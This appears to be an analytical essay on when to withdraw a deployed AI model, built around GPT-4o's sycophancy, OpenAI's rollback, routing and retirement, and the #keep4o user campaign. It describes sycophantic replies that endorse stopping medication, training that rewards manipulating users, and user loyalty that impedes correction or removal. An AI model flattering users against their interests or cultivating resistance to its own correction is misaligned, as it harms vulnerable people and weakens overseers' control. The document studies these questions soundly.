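# When to withdraw a deployed AI model on safety grounds despite user demand

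## What it means to withdraw a model, and the case of GPT-4o

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through chatbots and other firms' software. Withdrawing a model means ending access to it after release, for some or all users, for any reason. Most withdrawals are routine and happen when a company releases a newer model and stops paying to run the old one. The decision becomes contentious when many people still want the old model and there is evidence that its behaviour harms some of them.

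OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), as a flagship model that handled text, sound and images together (the "o" stands for "omni"). In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculated that it was then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, brought it back within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Governments can also force a withdrawal, as in June 2026, when a US government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline.

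### The app and the model behind it

ChatGPT is a product, with accounts, subscription plans, stored conversations and settings. The model is the part that produces the words. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training and which OpenAI keeps on its own servers. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), a memory of earlier chats, and filters. Each of these can change the replies without changing the weights.

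A model's weights can also change while the name users see stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. The August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gives little explanation beyond the fact that users tended to prefer the new version.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. Outside developers can request one by name through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. They can also request an alias, a name that points to whichever version OpenAI chooses. A developer's list in the 2026 forum thread *Deprecation notice* shows the alias "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. Another alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to whichever version was running in ChatGPT at the time. People who picked "GPT-4o" from the menu in the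 ChatGPT app received the current version and could not choose a snapshot.

A company can change the default model, which answers when a user picks nothing, and still leave the old model in the menu. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI changed the default and removed the old models from the menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users. The software developer Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from a consumer's account as soon as GPT-5 reached it, with no notice period, but remained available through the API.

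With routing, the model a user selects is not always the model that answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower "reasoning" model whatever the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system was switching models message by message. From 3 October OpenAI sent such messages to a version of GPT-5 instead. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive another model's replies in the conversations where the choice mattered most to them.

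These arrangements explain how a model can be removed from an app and still run elsewhere. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, but made no change to the API at that time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations remained, and newer models answered in them. ChatGPT's voice and image features also continued because they ran on separate models with a similar base.

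However, the GPT-4o that remained in the API was not quite the one ChatGPT's users had lost. In March 2025, OpenAI planned to release its improved GPT-4o as a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never did, so the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. OpenAI removed the alias that tracked ChatGPT's version from the API four days after the retirement. After that, only business and education customers could use the later GPT-4o, and their access ended in April.

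### From rollback to deletion

Deployment correction is any change or limit that a developer applies to a model already in use, from a filter to a full shutdown. A rollback, one of the milder forms, replaces a faulty update with the earlier version of the same model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025. In June 2025, it rolled back a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after an update because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

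A restriction keeps the model running but limits who may use it or for what. OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to paying users when it restored the model in August 2025, and the September 2025 routing restricted it by subject. A suspension ends access for a time, but the model may return. A retirement is planned, announced and usually permanent. Sometimes it is clear only later whether a withdrawal is a suspension or a retirement. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 7 August 2025, but by 12 August this had proved to be a suspension.

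Deleting a model destroys its weights, which is irreversible unless a copy survives. A developer can retire a model without deleting it. OpenAI defines a model as shut down when it "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", but tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using it after the shutdown date. To offer this, the company must keep the weights of at least some models it has shut down.

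All of this assumes that only the developer has the weights. In August 2025 OpenAI also published two open-weight models for others to run on their own machines, and a company cannot recall such a model from people who have downloaded it. The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond the harm people could already do or suffer with other available models. If users can easily switch to an equally harmful chatbot, withdrawing the first one prevents little harm.

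### Sycophancy and training on approval

The dispute over GPT-4o centres on a fault called sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with the user ahead of truth or the user's interests. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure pills because he feels fine, and asks whether that makes sense. A sycophantic reply would be, "It does. You know your body better than anyone." A sound reply would tell him that feeling fine may mean the pills are working, and that he should call his doctor today.

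*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, treats agreement as a fault only when the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment although the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. When OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025, it classed small acknowledgements such as "Good question" as warmth and defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". That definition is narrower than OpenAI's description, three months earlier, of the faulty GPT-4o update, which it said had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The difference matters for any decision that rests on a test, because a model could pass a test for flattery and still approve of the man stopping his pills.

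Training is part of the explanation. After a model has learned to predict text and been trained on examples of good replies, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores reflect human approval because developers build a reward from raters' choices between pairs of replies or from users' thumbs-up clicks.

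Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the most common model of such choices, the difference in reward between two replies equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Ideal training then reweights the original model's replies as follows:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

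Here β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model approves of the man's decision in 30% of its replies and corrects him in 70%, and that raters prefer the approving reply 60% of the time. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5. The share of approving replies rises from 30% to 39% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 5, where the raters' mild preference has made approval the model's usual reply.

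Shapira and colleagues show that sycophancy grows when agreeing replies are over-represented among high-reward replies. The growth also depends on how evenly the original model's replies were split between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If the model almost always corrected the user, there is hardly any agreement to amplify. In their experiments, agreeing replies often received higher rewards, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they examined.

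It is less certain whether real raters lean that way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three collections of human judgments. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival models, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. Excluding ties, both splits are about 59 to 41, close to the invented example. But much of the lean appeared where agreement was right, as with valid factual claims. It also almost disappeared in the third collection, Community Alignment (15.8% against 14.3%). For false claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The results evidently depend heavily on who does the rating and under what instructions.

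The Meta researchers also found sources of sycophancy other than human raters. Using an automated judge with scoring rules that stressed values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement in one small model by about 3 percentage points, compared with rules that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models. Approval-based training is thus one cause among several, though it has a documented part in GPT-4o's history. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in the April 2025 update, and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

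Developers often compare versions of a model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their ratings or usage. If user approval helped make a model sycophantic, we should expect high ratings in such a test from a sycophantic model as well as from a good one, so this measure of user demand can't reliably distinguish the two.

### GPT-4o's access history

The table follows OpenAI's notices where they exist. The API dates come from *Deprecations*, the page where OpenAI lists its shutdowns, and from a later revision of that page.

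| Date | Event | Access affected |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | ChatGPT and API |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls out an update that proves sycophantic | ChatGPT |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins a rollback, which takes about a day | ChatGPT |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and GPT-4o disappears without notice, as Willison reported | ChatGPT consumer plans; API unchanged |
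| 12 August 2025 | OpenAI restores GPT-4o to the menu | Paid ChatGPT plans |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces the routing of sensitive conversations | ChatGPT |
| 27 September 2025 | Turley confirms that routing is under test, by Wu's dating | ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | ChatGPT, except custom GPTs on business and education plans |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes "chatgpt-4o-latest" | API |
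| 3 April 2026 | OpenAI ends access through custom GPTs (chatbots that customers configure for themselves) | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's shutdown date for the May 2024 snapshot | API |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI's shutdown date for the August and November 2024 snapshots | API |

OpenAI gave consumers no notice of GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal, in a post that Willison quoted. In 2026 consumers received fifteen days' notice. Developers received three months' notice for "chatgpt-4o-latest" and six for the May 2024 snapshot.

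OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last two snapshots, although it promises on the same page to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and the page lists no such concern for either snapshot. OpenAI also scheduled withdrawals from the app and the API separately throughout. In November 2025, it gave notice that the chat version would be removed from the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that a spokesperson stressed that the timeline applied only to the API, and that OpenAI had not announced any schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

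### Five positions

People who accept this chronology still disagree about what should have determined whether GPT-4o was withdrawn. Some think a developer should withdraw a model for insufficient alignment, even if users object. By this they mean that the model's behavior falls far enough short of how it should behave to count against keeping it in use. The Keep4o campaigners think a model people value should stay available, whether they rely on it for work or have a relational attachment to it, a bond with the model as a companion or confidant. Others would keep the model in service and use rollbacks, retraining or routing to correct the particular fault. OpenAI's stated position in 2026 was that retiring a model is reasonable once newer models offer what users liked about it and few people still choose it, in this case 0.1% of users each day. Advocates of risk thresholds want developers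 to commit in advance to acting at a specified level of risk, and to check for it with safety evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how often a model behaves harmfully under stated conditions.

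## The case for withdrawing an insufficiently aligned model

On 6 November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as Roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Roon later deleted the post, according to Wu, who recorded its date and wording. Wu confirmed Roon's job from the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 document whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

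By then, GPT-4o had been back in the menu for almost three months. In a Chinese-language press release, the #keep4o campaigners report that Sam Altman said on a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire it. Eight days later, Roon, an OpenAI employee, publicly wished for its retirement. The campaigners also say that Roon was addressing a user in visible emotional distress, and they condemn the post as deliberate hostility towards people in "digital bereavement".

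Other reactions focused on the word "dies". *AI Craziness* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quoted one reply that paired the post with Roon's earlier remark that the models are alive, and another that pointed out that it makes little sense to hope something dies unless it is alive. Another user posted what Mowshowitz read as more or less a death threat. On 10 November, *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of a talk show, reported that OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages about the model, many apparently written by AI.

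Roon's own view was more divided than the post suggests. In August he had written that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He meant the rare, strange conversations, which he had not realised were so numerous until OpenAI tried to remove the model. But he also described many messages from extremely depressed people who said that talking to a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, kept them from getting worse. He thought this was "probably a good thing" unless it replaced something better in the long term, and he did not think anyone could settle that from afar.

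### What "insufficiently aligned" could mean

Roon did not define "insufficiently aligned", which could mean at least four things. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes to a chatbot, "I'm stopping my lithium tomorrow. I feel well and the pills make me dull." The model replies, "That takes courage. You know your own mind better than any doctor." Stopping lithium suddenly can bring on a relapse.

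The simplest complaint is that the model breaks its developer's published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its passage on sycophancy, which Nolan (2025) quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* when the April 2025 update went wrong, says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to such documents, uses the same update as an example of the gap between rules and behaviour. The lithium reply is a fault by this standard, and an outsider can establish that without knowing anything more about the woman.

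The verdict is less obvious if she had earlier told the chatbot to support her decisions and not lecture her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, which users can override, though in some cases only by explicit instruction. Users can't override the hard rules, which cover behaviour that could contribute to direct physical harm. The lithium reply therefore probably breaks the Spec whether or not she gave that instruction, but praising a bad poem at a user's request may not.

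Breaking its developer's rules can't be sufficient grounds for withdrawing a model, because every model does so sometimes. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of their actual behaviour. When training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, the company treats this as "a serious bug" and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. A developer could therefore remove this kind of misalignment by editing a document. It is more useful to compare how often models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Instant 82%, though part of the gap arises because OpenAI had changed the Spec since training the older model.

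A deeper complaint is that the model puts users' momentary approval ahead of what they would want given the facts and time to think. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it launched a model update because users who had tried it liked it, even though some of its expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI later said this had been the wrong call.

Whether a reply serves a user's considered interests depends on the user as well as the words. If the woman, on a calmer day, would want above all to avoid another episode, the reply fails her. If she and her psychiatrist have spent months reducing the dose and tomorrow is the last step, the same reply does her no harm, and a lecture would be worse. The model still broke the Spec by approving without asking. It could not have known which situation she was in, so a sound reply would have begun with a question.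 The commentator snav, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks this was GPT-4o's particular weakness. According to snav, the model formed a picture of the user, hid the gaps in it, and presented the result with extreme confidence and as positively as possible.

We can also judge a model by its effects on all its users, and call it misaligned if it harms a vulnerable minority even though most users gain. Altman came close to this in October 2025, when he said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want" (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). To see how this differs from the previous standard, suppose that 10,000 people with no such plan send messages like the woman's and get the same cheerful reply. Of these, 9,900 ring their doctor anyway, and 100 stop the drug and relapse. All 10,000 replies were bad if we judge by considered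 interests, but if we judge by harm to a minority, we count the 100 people hurt and need to know whether another model would have hurt fewer.

Some vulnerable users, not only the less vulnerable majority, reported benefiting from GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder, and the messages to Roon were similar. If a model helps some desperate people and harms others, withdrawing it shifts risk within the vulnerable group, so the case for withdrawal needs more than evidence that some of that group were harmed.

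### Loyalty as a safety problem

Finally, someone might call a model insufficiently aligned because it wins such loyalty that people resist its correction or removal. Developers can't foresee every fault before release, so safety depends partly on their being able to change or remove a model afterwards. Users who will fight to keep a model weaken that safeguard, as OpenAI found in August 2025.

Approval-based training rewards some replies that also make people fond of the model, so a developer who trains this way may be strengthening the traits that later make the model hard to withdraw. GPT-4o could have gained its defenders this way without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. Mowshowitz adds that some campaigners repeatedly posted GPT-4o's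 outputs verbatim, so the model wrote part of the public case for keeping it. However, Mowshowitz also says that only a very small percentage of users end up "mind controlled" and that most of the campaigners are not among them.

It is a mistake to treat loyalty as a fault, because people are loyal to good things too. Patients protest when a health service closes a well-run clinic. A Syracuse University study of the campaign, as summarised by The Decoder, found that attachment alone did not drive the protest, and that the key driver was being forced to switch without a choice. Also, if a protest counts as evidence that the model has captured the protesters, no user can defend the model without adding to the case against it.

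Suppose that, in the lithium example, the model had told the woman that feeling better may be the drug's effect and urged her to call her psychiatrist before missing a dose. She calls, stays well, and a year later signs a petition to save the model. Her signature would wrongly count as a symptom of misalignment, even though the reply followed the Spec, served her considered interests and hurt no one. We could avoid this by counting only loyalty that the model won by means she would reject if she saw them clearly, such as flattery or remarks that turned her against her friends. But then the fault is the model's disregard for her considered interests, and the loyalty is one of its consequences.

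The claim still has some merit as a point about oversight, because even well-earned user loyalty makes a model harder to withdraw if someone later finds a serious fault in it. A developer therefore has reason to investigate a suspected fault early, while few people are attached to the model, and to avoid training methods that build attachment faster than anyone can check the reasons for it.

### The argument for withdrawal

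Roon gave a verdict without an argument. The critics of GPT-4o have between them supplied most of one:

1. The fault lies in the model's weights.
2. Patches around the weights, such as system prompts, filters and routing, do not reach it.
3. A safer substitute exists.
4. The people whom the model harms cannot protect themselves.
5. Therefore the developer should withdraw the model, even if many users want to keep it.

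Approval-based training, described in the previous section, is the main support for the first premise. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) suggests that once training has rewarded sycophancy enough, a model may acquire a general drive towards it that is extremely difficult to remove. It also quotes the technology executive Emmett Shear on why users are a dangerous source of reward. When a model learns to cheat on mathematics problems, its answers fail when someone relies on them, but when it learns from users' reactions, the shortcut it finds is to manipulate the users.

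OpenAI's account of the events of April 2025 gives some reason to doubt that the fault lies entirely in the weights. According to OpenAI, a change to the system prompt removed much of the harm before the rollback began, and users' stored memories had in some cases made the sycophancy worse. Defenders of the premise can reply that an instruction only suppresses a tendency that is still present. They can also cite The Decoder's report that the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, and a forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, which argues that the model remained a major driver of delusions and suicides after the rollback. The fault therefore seems to have outlasted one bad update. Mowshowitz conjectures that it was nearly impossible to train away, but nothing OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4o's training settles the question.

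The best evidence for the second premise is a Wall Street Journal report. As The Decoder relays it, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Routing could keep GPT-4o away from the conversations where it was dangerous without repairing it, but only if the system recognised those conversations. The lithium message is cheerful, so a filter that looks for acute distress could easily miss it. A system that judges one message at a time also can't do much about a dependence that builds up over months. Mowshowitz objects to routing because OpenAI was taking away what people had chosen while pretending not to. Mowshowitz would have had the company either let people opt in to GPT-4o, perhaps with a disclaimer, or announce an end date and remove it.

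Retraining escapes the second premise because it changes the weights, but it may not give users what they are asking for. Mowshowitz thinks a version of GPT-4o with the good traits and without the bad is clearly possible but extremely difficult to make, because the traits that make the model unsafe are also the reasons people want it. If so, a thorough correction would feel to its most devoted users much like a withdrawal, even if the model kept its name. This doesn't show that withdrawal is better than retraining, but opponents of withdrawal can't assume that retraining would spare those users their loss.

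OpenAI's own evaluations support the third premise. In addition to the Model Spec results, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety report on a later model, states that the model outperformed its predecessors on all the company's simulated mental-health conversations. Keeman and Keeman, however, found GPT-5-mini better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis but somewhat worse at avoiding harmful or out-of-scope advice, and both abilities matter for a woman who announces a plan to stop lithium. Their comparison is limited because it used the smallest GPT-5 model and the API's GPT-4o instead of the version in ChatGPT. A defender of withdrawal can also argue that missing a crisis is the graver error, which Keeman and Keeman themselves assume by giving crisis detection the largest weight in their overall score.

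A safer model also has to be one that people will use. According to a view Mowshowitz attributes to Roon, GPT-4o was often a substitute for no company at all, so some users may lose the chatbot they confided in without replacing it. Others may move to a rival that is just as sycophantic. The usual answer, that a developer is responsible for its own product and can't justify a harmful one by pointing to competitors, is a reasonable view of the developer's duty but doesn't make these outcomes less likely. If the aim of withdrawal is to reduce harm, the third premise has to be about what users will do next, and comparing two models' replies to the same prompts can't establish that.

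The premise about self-protection rests on sycophancy being harder for users to notice than other faults. People can usually tell when a chatbot is rude or useless, but once it has persuaded them that they are thinking clearly, they can't notice the fault. snav writes that GPT-4o "expects you to lay on the brakes against the frame yourself". Mowshowitz corrects this slightly, saying that the model simply applies no brakes, and judges it clearly unhealthy for ordinary people, who make up most of its users.

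Many users resent that description. One of them, Kore, says in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints that it is dehumanising to describe people who found a connection with GPT-4o as zombies, and that the label is an excuse to dismiss them. The serious objection behind this is that adults may drink, gamble and join strict religious orders, and a risk to a few does not normally justify taking the choice away from everyone else. As a compromise, another commenter proposed keeping GPT-4o in the API, but only for users who pass a test of "cogsec" (cognitive security, meaning resistance to manipulation).

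Such a test would preserve the majority's choice, but it could miss vulnerability that comes and goes. The woman in the example might pass easily in March and be manic in September, when she would be least willing to take the test again. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for people whose judgement is impaired when they use the model, and much weaker for a novelist who wants help with dialogue. It supports keeping GPT-4o from the first group, but it supports keeping it from the second only if no one can reliably tell the two groups apart.

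The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. A model could have an incurable fault, a safer successor and helpless victims, and still do so much good that removing it would leave people worse off. The argument also needs the premise that the harm withdrawal prevents outweighs what users lose. Mowshowitz, who favours a clean end with fair warning, largely skips this premise. Roon addressed it directly, but his remark that one can't judge the matter from afar seems at odds with his hope that the model would die soon. The two are consistent if he thought that a developer should not keep experimenting on people in crisis when nobody can weigh the benefits against the harms. That rule is defensible under uncertainty, but someone who believes GPT-4o saved their life could apply the same caution to its removal.

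### Dangerous capability in a well-behaved model

A developer may also have grounds to withdraw a model that is not misaligned in any of these ways. A model might follow its rules faithfully, give the woman on lithium excellent advice, and also be so good at finding flaws in software that a criminal who tricked it could shut down a hospital. The danger comes from what other people could do with the model, not from how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should behave, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers risks from advanced capabilities and the safeguards they require.

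The argument for withdrawal applies differently when a model could help someone attack a hospital's computer systems. A newer model is likely to be more capable, so the safe substitute may well be an older one. Limiting access to vetted customers is promising here, since the hospital's own security team can use the model to find security flaws before attackers do. That remedy works poorly for sycophancy, because the people most eager for access may be those most at risk. The victims of an attack never chose to use the model, so the consent of its users counts for much less.

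In spring 2025, according to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. That commitment was about launches, and withdrawing a model already in use is harder to justify because people have come to rely on it.

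The difference also affects how fast a developer should act. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should give users at least several months to move from one model to another, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The hospital case could fall under that exception and justify an overnight shutdown. GPT-4o's faults, even if grave for some users, would more naturally call for retirement with notice and stronger protection for vulnerable users during the notice period.

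## The case for keeping a model its users want

Users campaigned on X in August 2025 to keep GPT-4o, under the hashtag #keep4o. They have no single manifesto, but most of what they wrote comes down to four claims: that adults may choose their own tools, that GPT-4o helped people, that its successors did not replace what it gave them, and that OpenAI took it away from paying customers without consulting them or giving adequate notice. All four claims are compatible with admitting that GPT-4o flattered its users.

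### Adults and their tools

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user from the first protest who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition by paying users, quotes Altman's own phrase "Treat adult users like adults". OpenAI repeated this principle in its notice of GPT-4o's retirement, when describing its progress towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s.

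The case rests on the view that taking a choice away from a competent adult requires justification. Campaigners can accept that some users need protection and still ask for a narrower restriction than withdrawal. OpenAI was already estimating users' ages in most markets to identify under-18s, and only subscribers could select GPT-4o. However, age checks don't protect adults in crisis.

Jessica R, in *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users*, proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would make GPT-5 the default and give subscribers a "Legacy Access" toggle to keep GPT-4o indefinitely. This would not affect other users' choices, but it would commit OpenAI to running and monitoring an ageing model with no end date.

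Users' freedom to choose among available tools does not normally oblige a company to keep offering a particular one. A publisher may let a book go out of print, but readers keep their copies and can resell them. ChatGPT subscribers keep only their old conversations, because OpenAI holds the weights, and when it withdraws a model completely, nobody can choose it any more. This is why arguments from user choice lead so readily to demands for the weights.

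### What GPT-4o gave people, and what came after

The campaign's petitions contain many accounts of benefit. On Change.org's page *4o*, a writer with a spinal cord injury who had feared losing mental ability credits the model with helping them write daily again. A neurodivergent Reddit user, quoted in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, valued a space that adapted to their brain instead of requiring their brain to adapt. *OpenAI should not discontinue ChatGPT model 4o* states that many users relied on the model's steady presence to cope with stress, anxiety and isolation.

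Users' accounts of how a model helped them deserve different amounts of trust. A writer is well placed to judge whether it helped, since they can see whether the pages got written. Someone who says it eased their depression is also reporting something real, but they can't know how they would have fared with another model, a friend or nothing. A sycophantic model could also make a person feel better while their situation got worse. That possibility justifies looking for further evidence, but not assuming that the person is mistaken.

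OpenAI said it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with base styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Campaigners said this was not enough. Some thought the new models did the job worse. One Reddit user, in a comment Willison reproduced, wrote that creative collaboration, roleplay and long conversations felt different enough in GPT-5 to affect their ability to work. Others felt that no other model could be the one they knew. A user in Lai's collection wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

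OpenAI could test the complaint about performance by showing users unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and its successor, over long conversations as well as single messages, and seeing whether they still preferred GPT-4o. No test could satisfy the user who misses Rui, because any successor is a different model. A developer can't owe its users an identical model, because then it could never retire one that anyone was attached to, but it can reasonably owe them a substitute that works as well for their purposes.

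Platformer's less flattering explanation of the August protest is that users hate change to any product. Later events neither confirm nor refute this. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, six months after GPT-5 appeared, when unfamiliarity should have worn off. But the campaigners had GPT-4o back during those months, so they had never had to get used to anything else. Wu found that posting declined gradually after the retirement.

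### What two studies of the campaign found

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of content. About 27% of posts showed relational attachment, and about 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, such as building the model into one's work. About 6% showed both, and 59% were marked for none of the ten kinds.

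The 13% figure for work probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for productivity and automating tasks, and one for over-reliance in making decisions. Most of the 13% appears to come from a code called "personal relevance", which covers users who felt respected, validated and understood. Lai quotes people whose work suffered, including a creative professional who described a heavy blow to their business, but such posts were a small part of this sample.

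Lai also tested whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to appeal to rights. A program searched each post for wording about rights, consent or a say in decisions, and for wording about lost choice, which it graded from 0 (none) to 3 (coercive terms such as "forced"). Of the posts with any wording about lost choice, 27.7% also appealed to rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The risk ratio (the first share divided by the second) was 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For explicit or coercive wording alone, it was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). The same wording had no clear link with the language of grief and companionship (risk ratio 1.12, 0.64 to 1.96).

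Lai's abstract calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst", and The Decoder's summary calls it the key driver. The numbers support only an association, as Lai acknowledges in the analysis. The higher ratio depends on 31 posts with coercive wording, 16 of which appealed to rights. Another 41 posts mentioned the removal of choice in milder terms, and they appealed to rights no more often than the rest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few people's habits could have produced much of the pattern. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them and then demands a say may also be making one complaint in two ways.

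Wu analyzed a much larger set of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified them using Wu's written definitions. It identified explicit reasons for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to changes to it, in 22,879 posts, with up to two reasons per post. Trust and relational continuity appeared in 36.7% of these posts, interaction style and response quality in 30.6%, users' rights in 29.2%, and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28.2%. About a third of the posts that appealed to rights gave no other reason, compared with a tenth of those that praised the model's style. Some campaigners' posts objected to OpenAI's conduct without mentioning any bond with the model.

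So far, Wu has reported checks only on the reasons, using 200 posts. One human researcher recoded the posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority label from five AI models. Agreement on the main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to show that several reasons were common, but too low to rank reasons within a few points of each other.

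Neither study can establish what GPT-4o's users in general wanted. People who were glad to see the model go, or whom it had harmed, had little reason to post under #keep4o. Wu's collection includes fewer than one account for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Not posting isn't evidence of indifference, since most people never post about software they miss. Even campaigners' public posts are an uncertain guide to their motives. Lai points out that people may heighten their grief for an audience. Others may have written about rights because they feared ridicule for writing about love.

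The main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT similarly doesn't show whether the people who signed it still care. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported 21,900 signatures in February 2026, and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported 23,930 on 11 October. Such slow growth suggests that the campaign had already reached most of the people it was going to reach.

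Posts by committed campaigners can still disprove sweeping claims about the campaigners. A few dozen posts are enough to show that some people used GPT-4o for work and that some objected on principle. A developer can also use the posts to identify particular failures to check, such as a successor that loses track of the plot in a long story. To learn how common any of this was, OpenAI would have to survey a random sample of users or examine its own records.

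### Notice and consultation

The complaint about notice rests on what OpenAI had said, not on how anyone felt about GPT-4o. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any second removal. Turley went further in an August 2025 interview with The Verge, which techyes reproduces, saying OpenAI would want to give people a heads-up "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans".

Consumers then received fifteen days' notice. OpenAI normally promises API customers at least three months, even for specialised variants such as chat versions. It mentions notice as short as two weeks only for preview models, which it advises customers not to use for critical work unless they can move quickly. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month according to VentureBeat, thus got about as much notice as a developer might get for a preview model.

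OpenAI could reply that a subscriber can cancel at any time, whereas a developer has to rewrite and test software. It could add that nobody could have assumed the model was permanent, because Altman said in August that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Both points are fair, but a novelist halfway through a book also has work to move. Neither point explains why consumers could not have had three months' warning, since OpenAI gave no safety reason for haste in its retirement notice.

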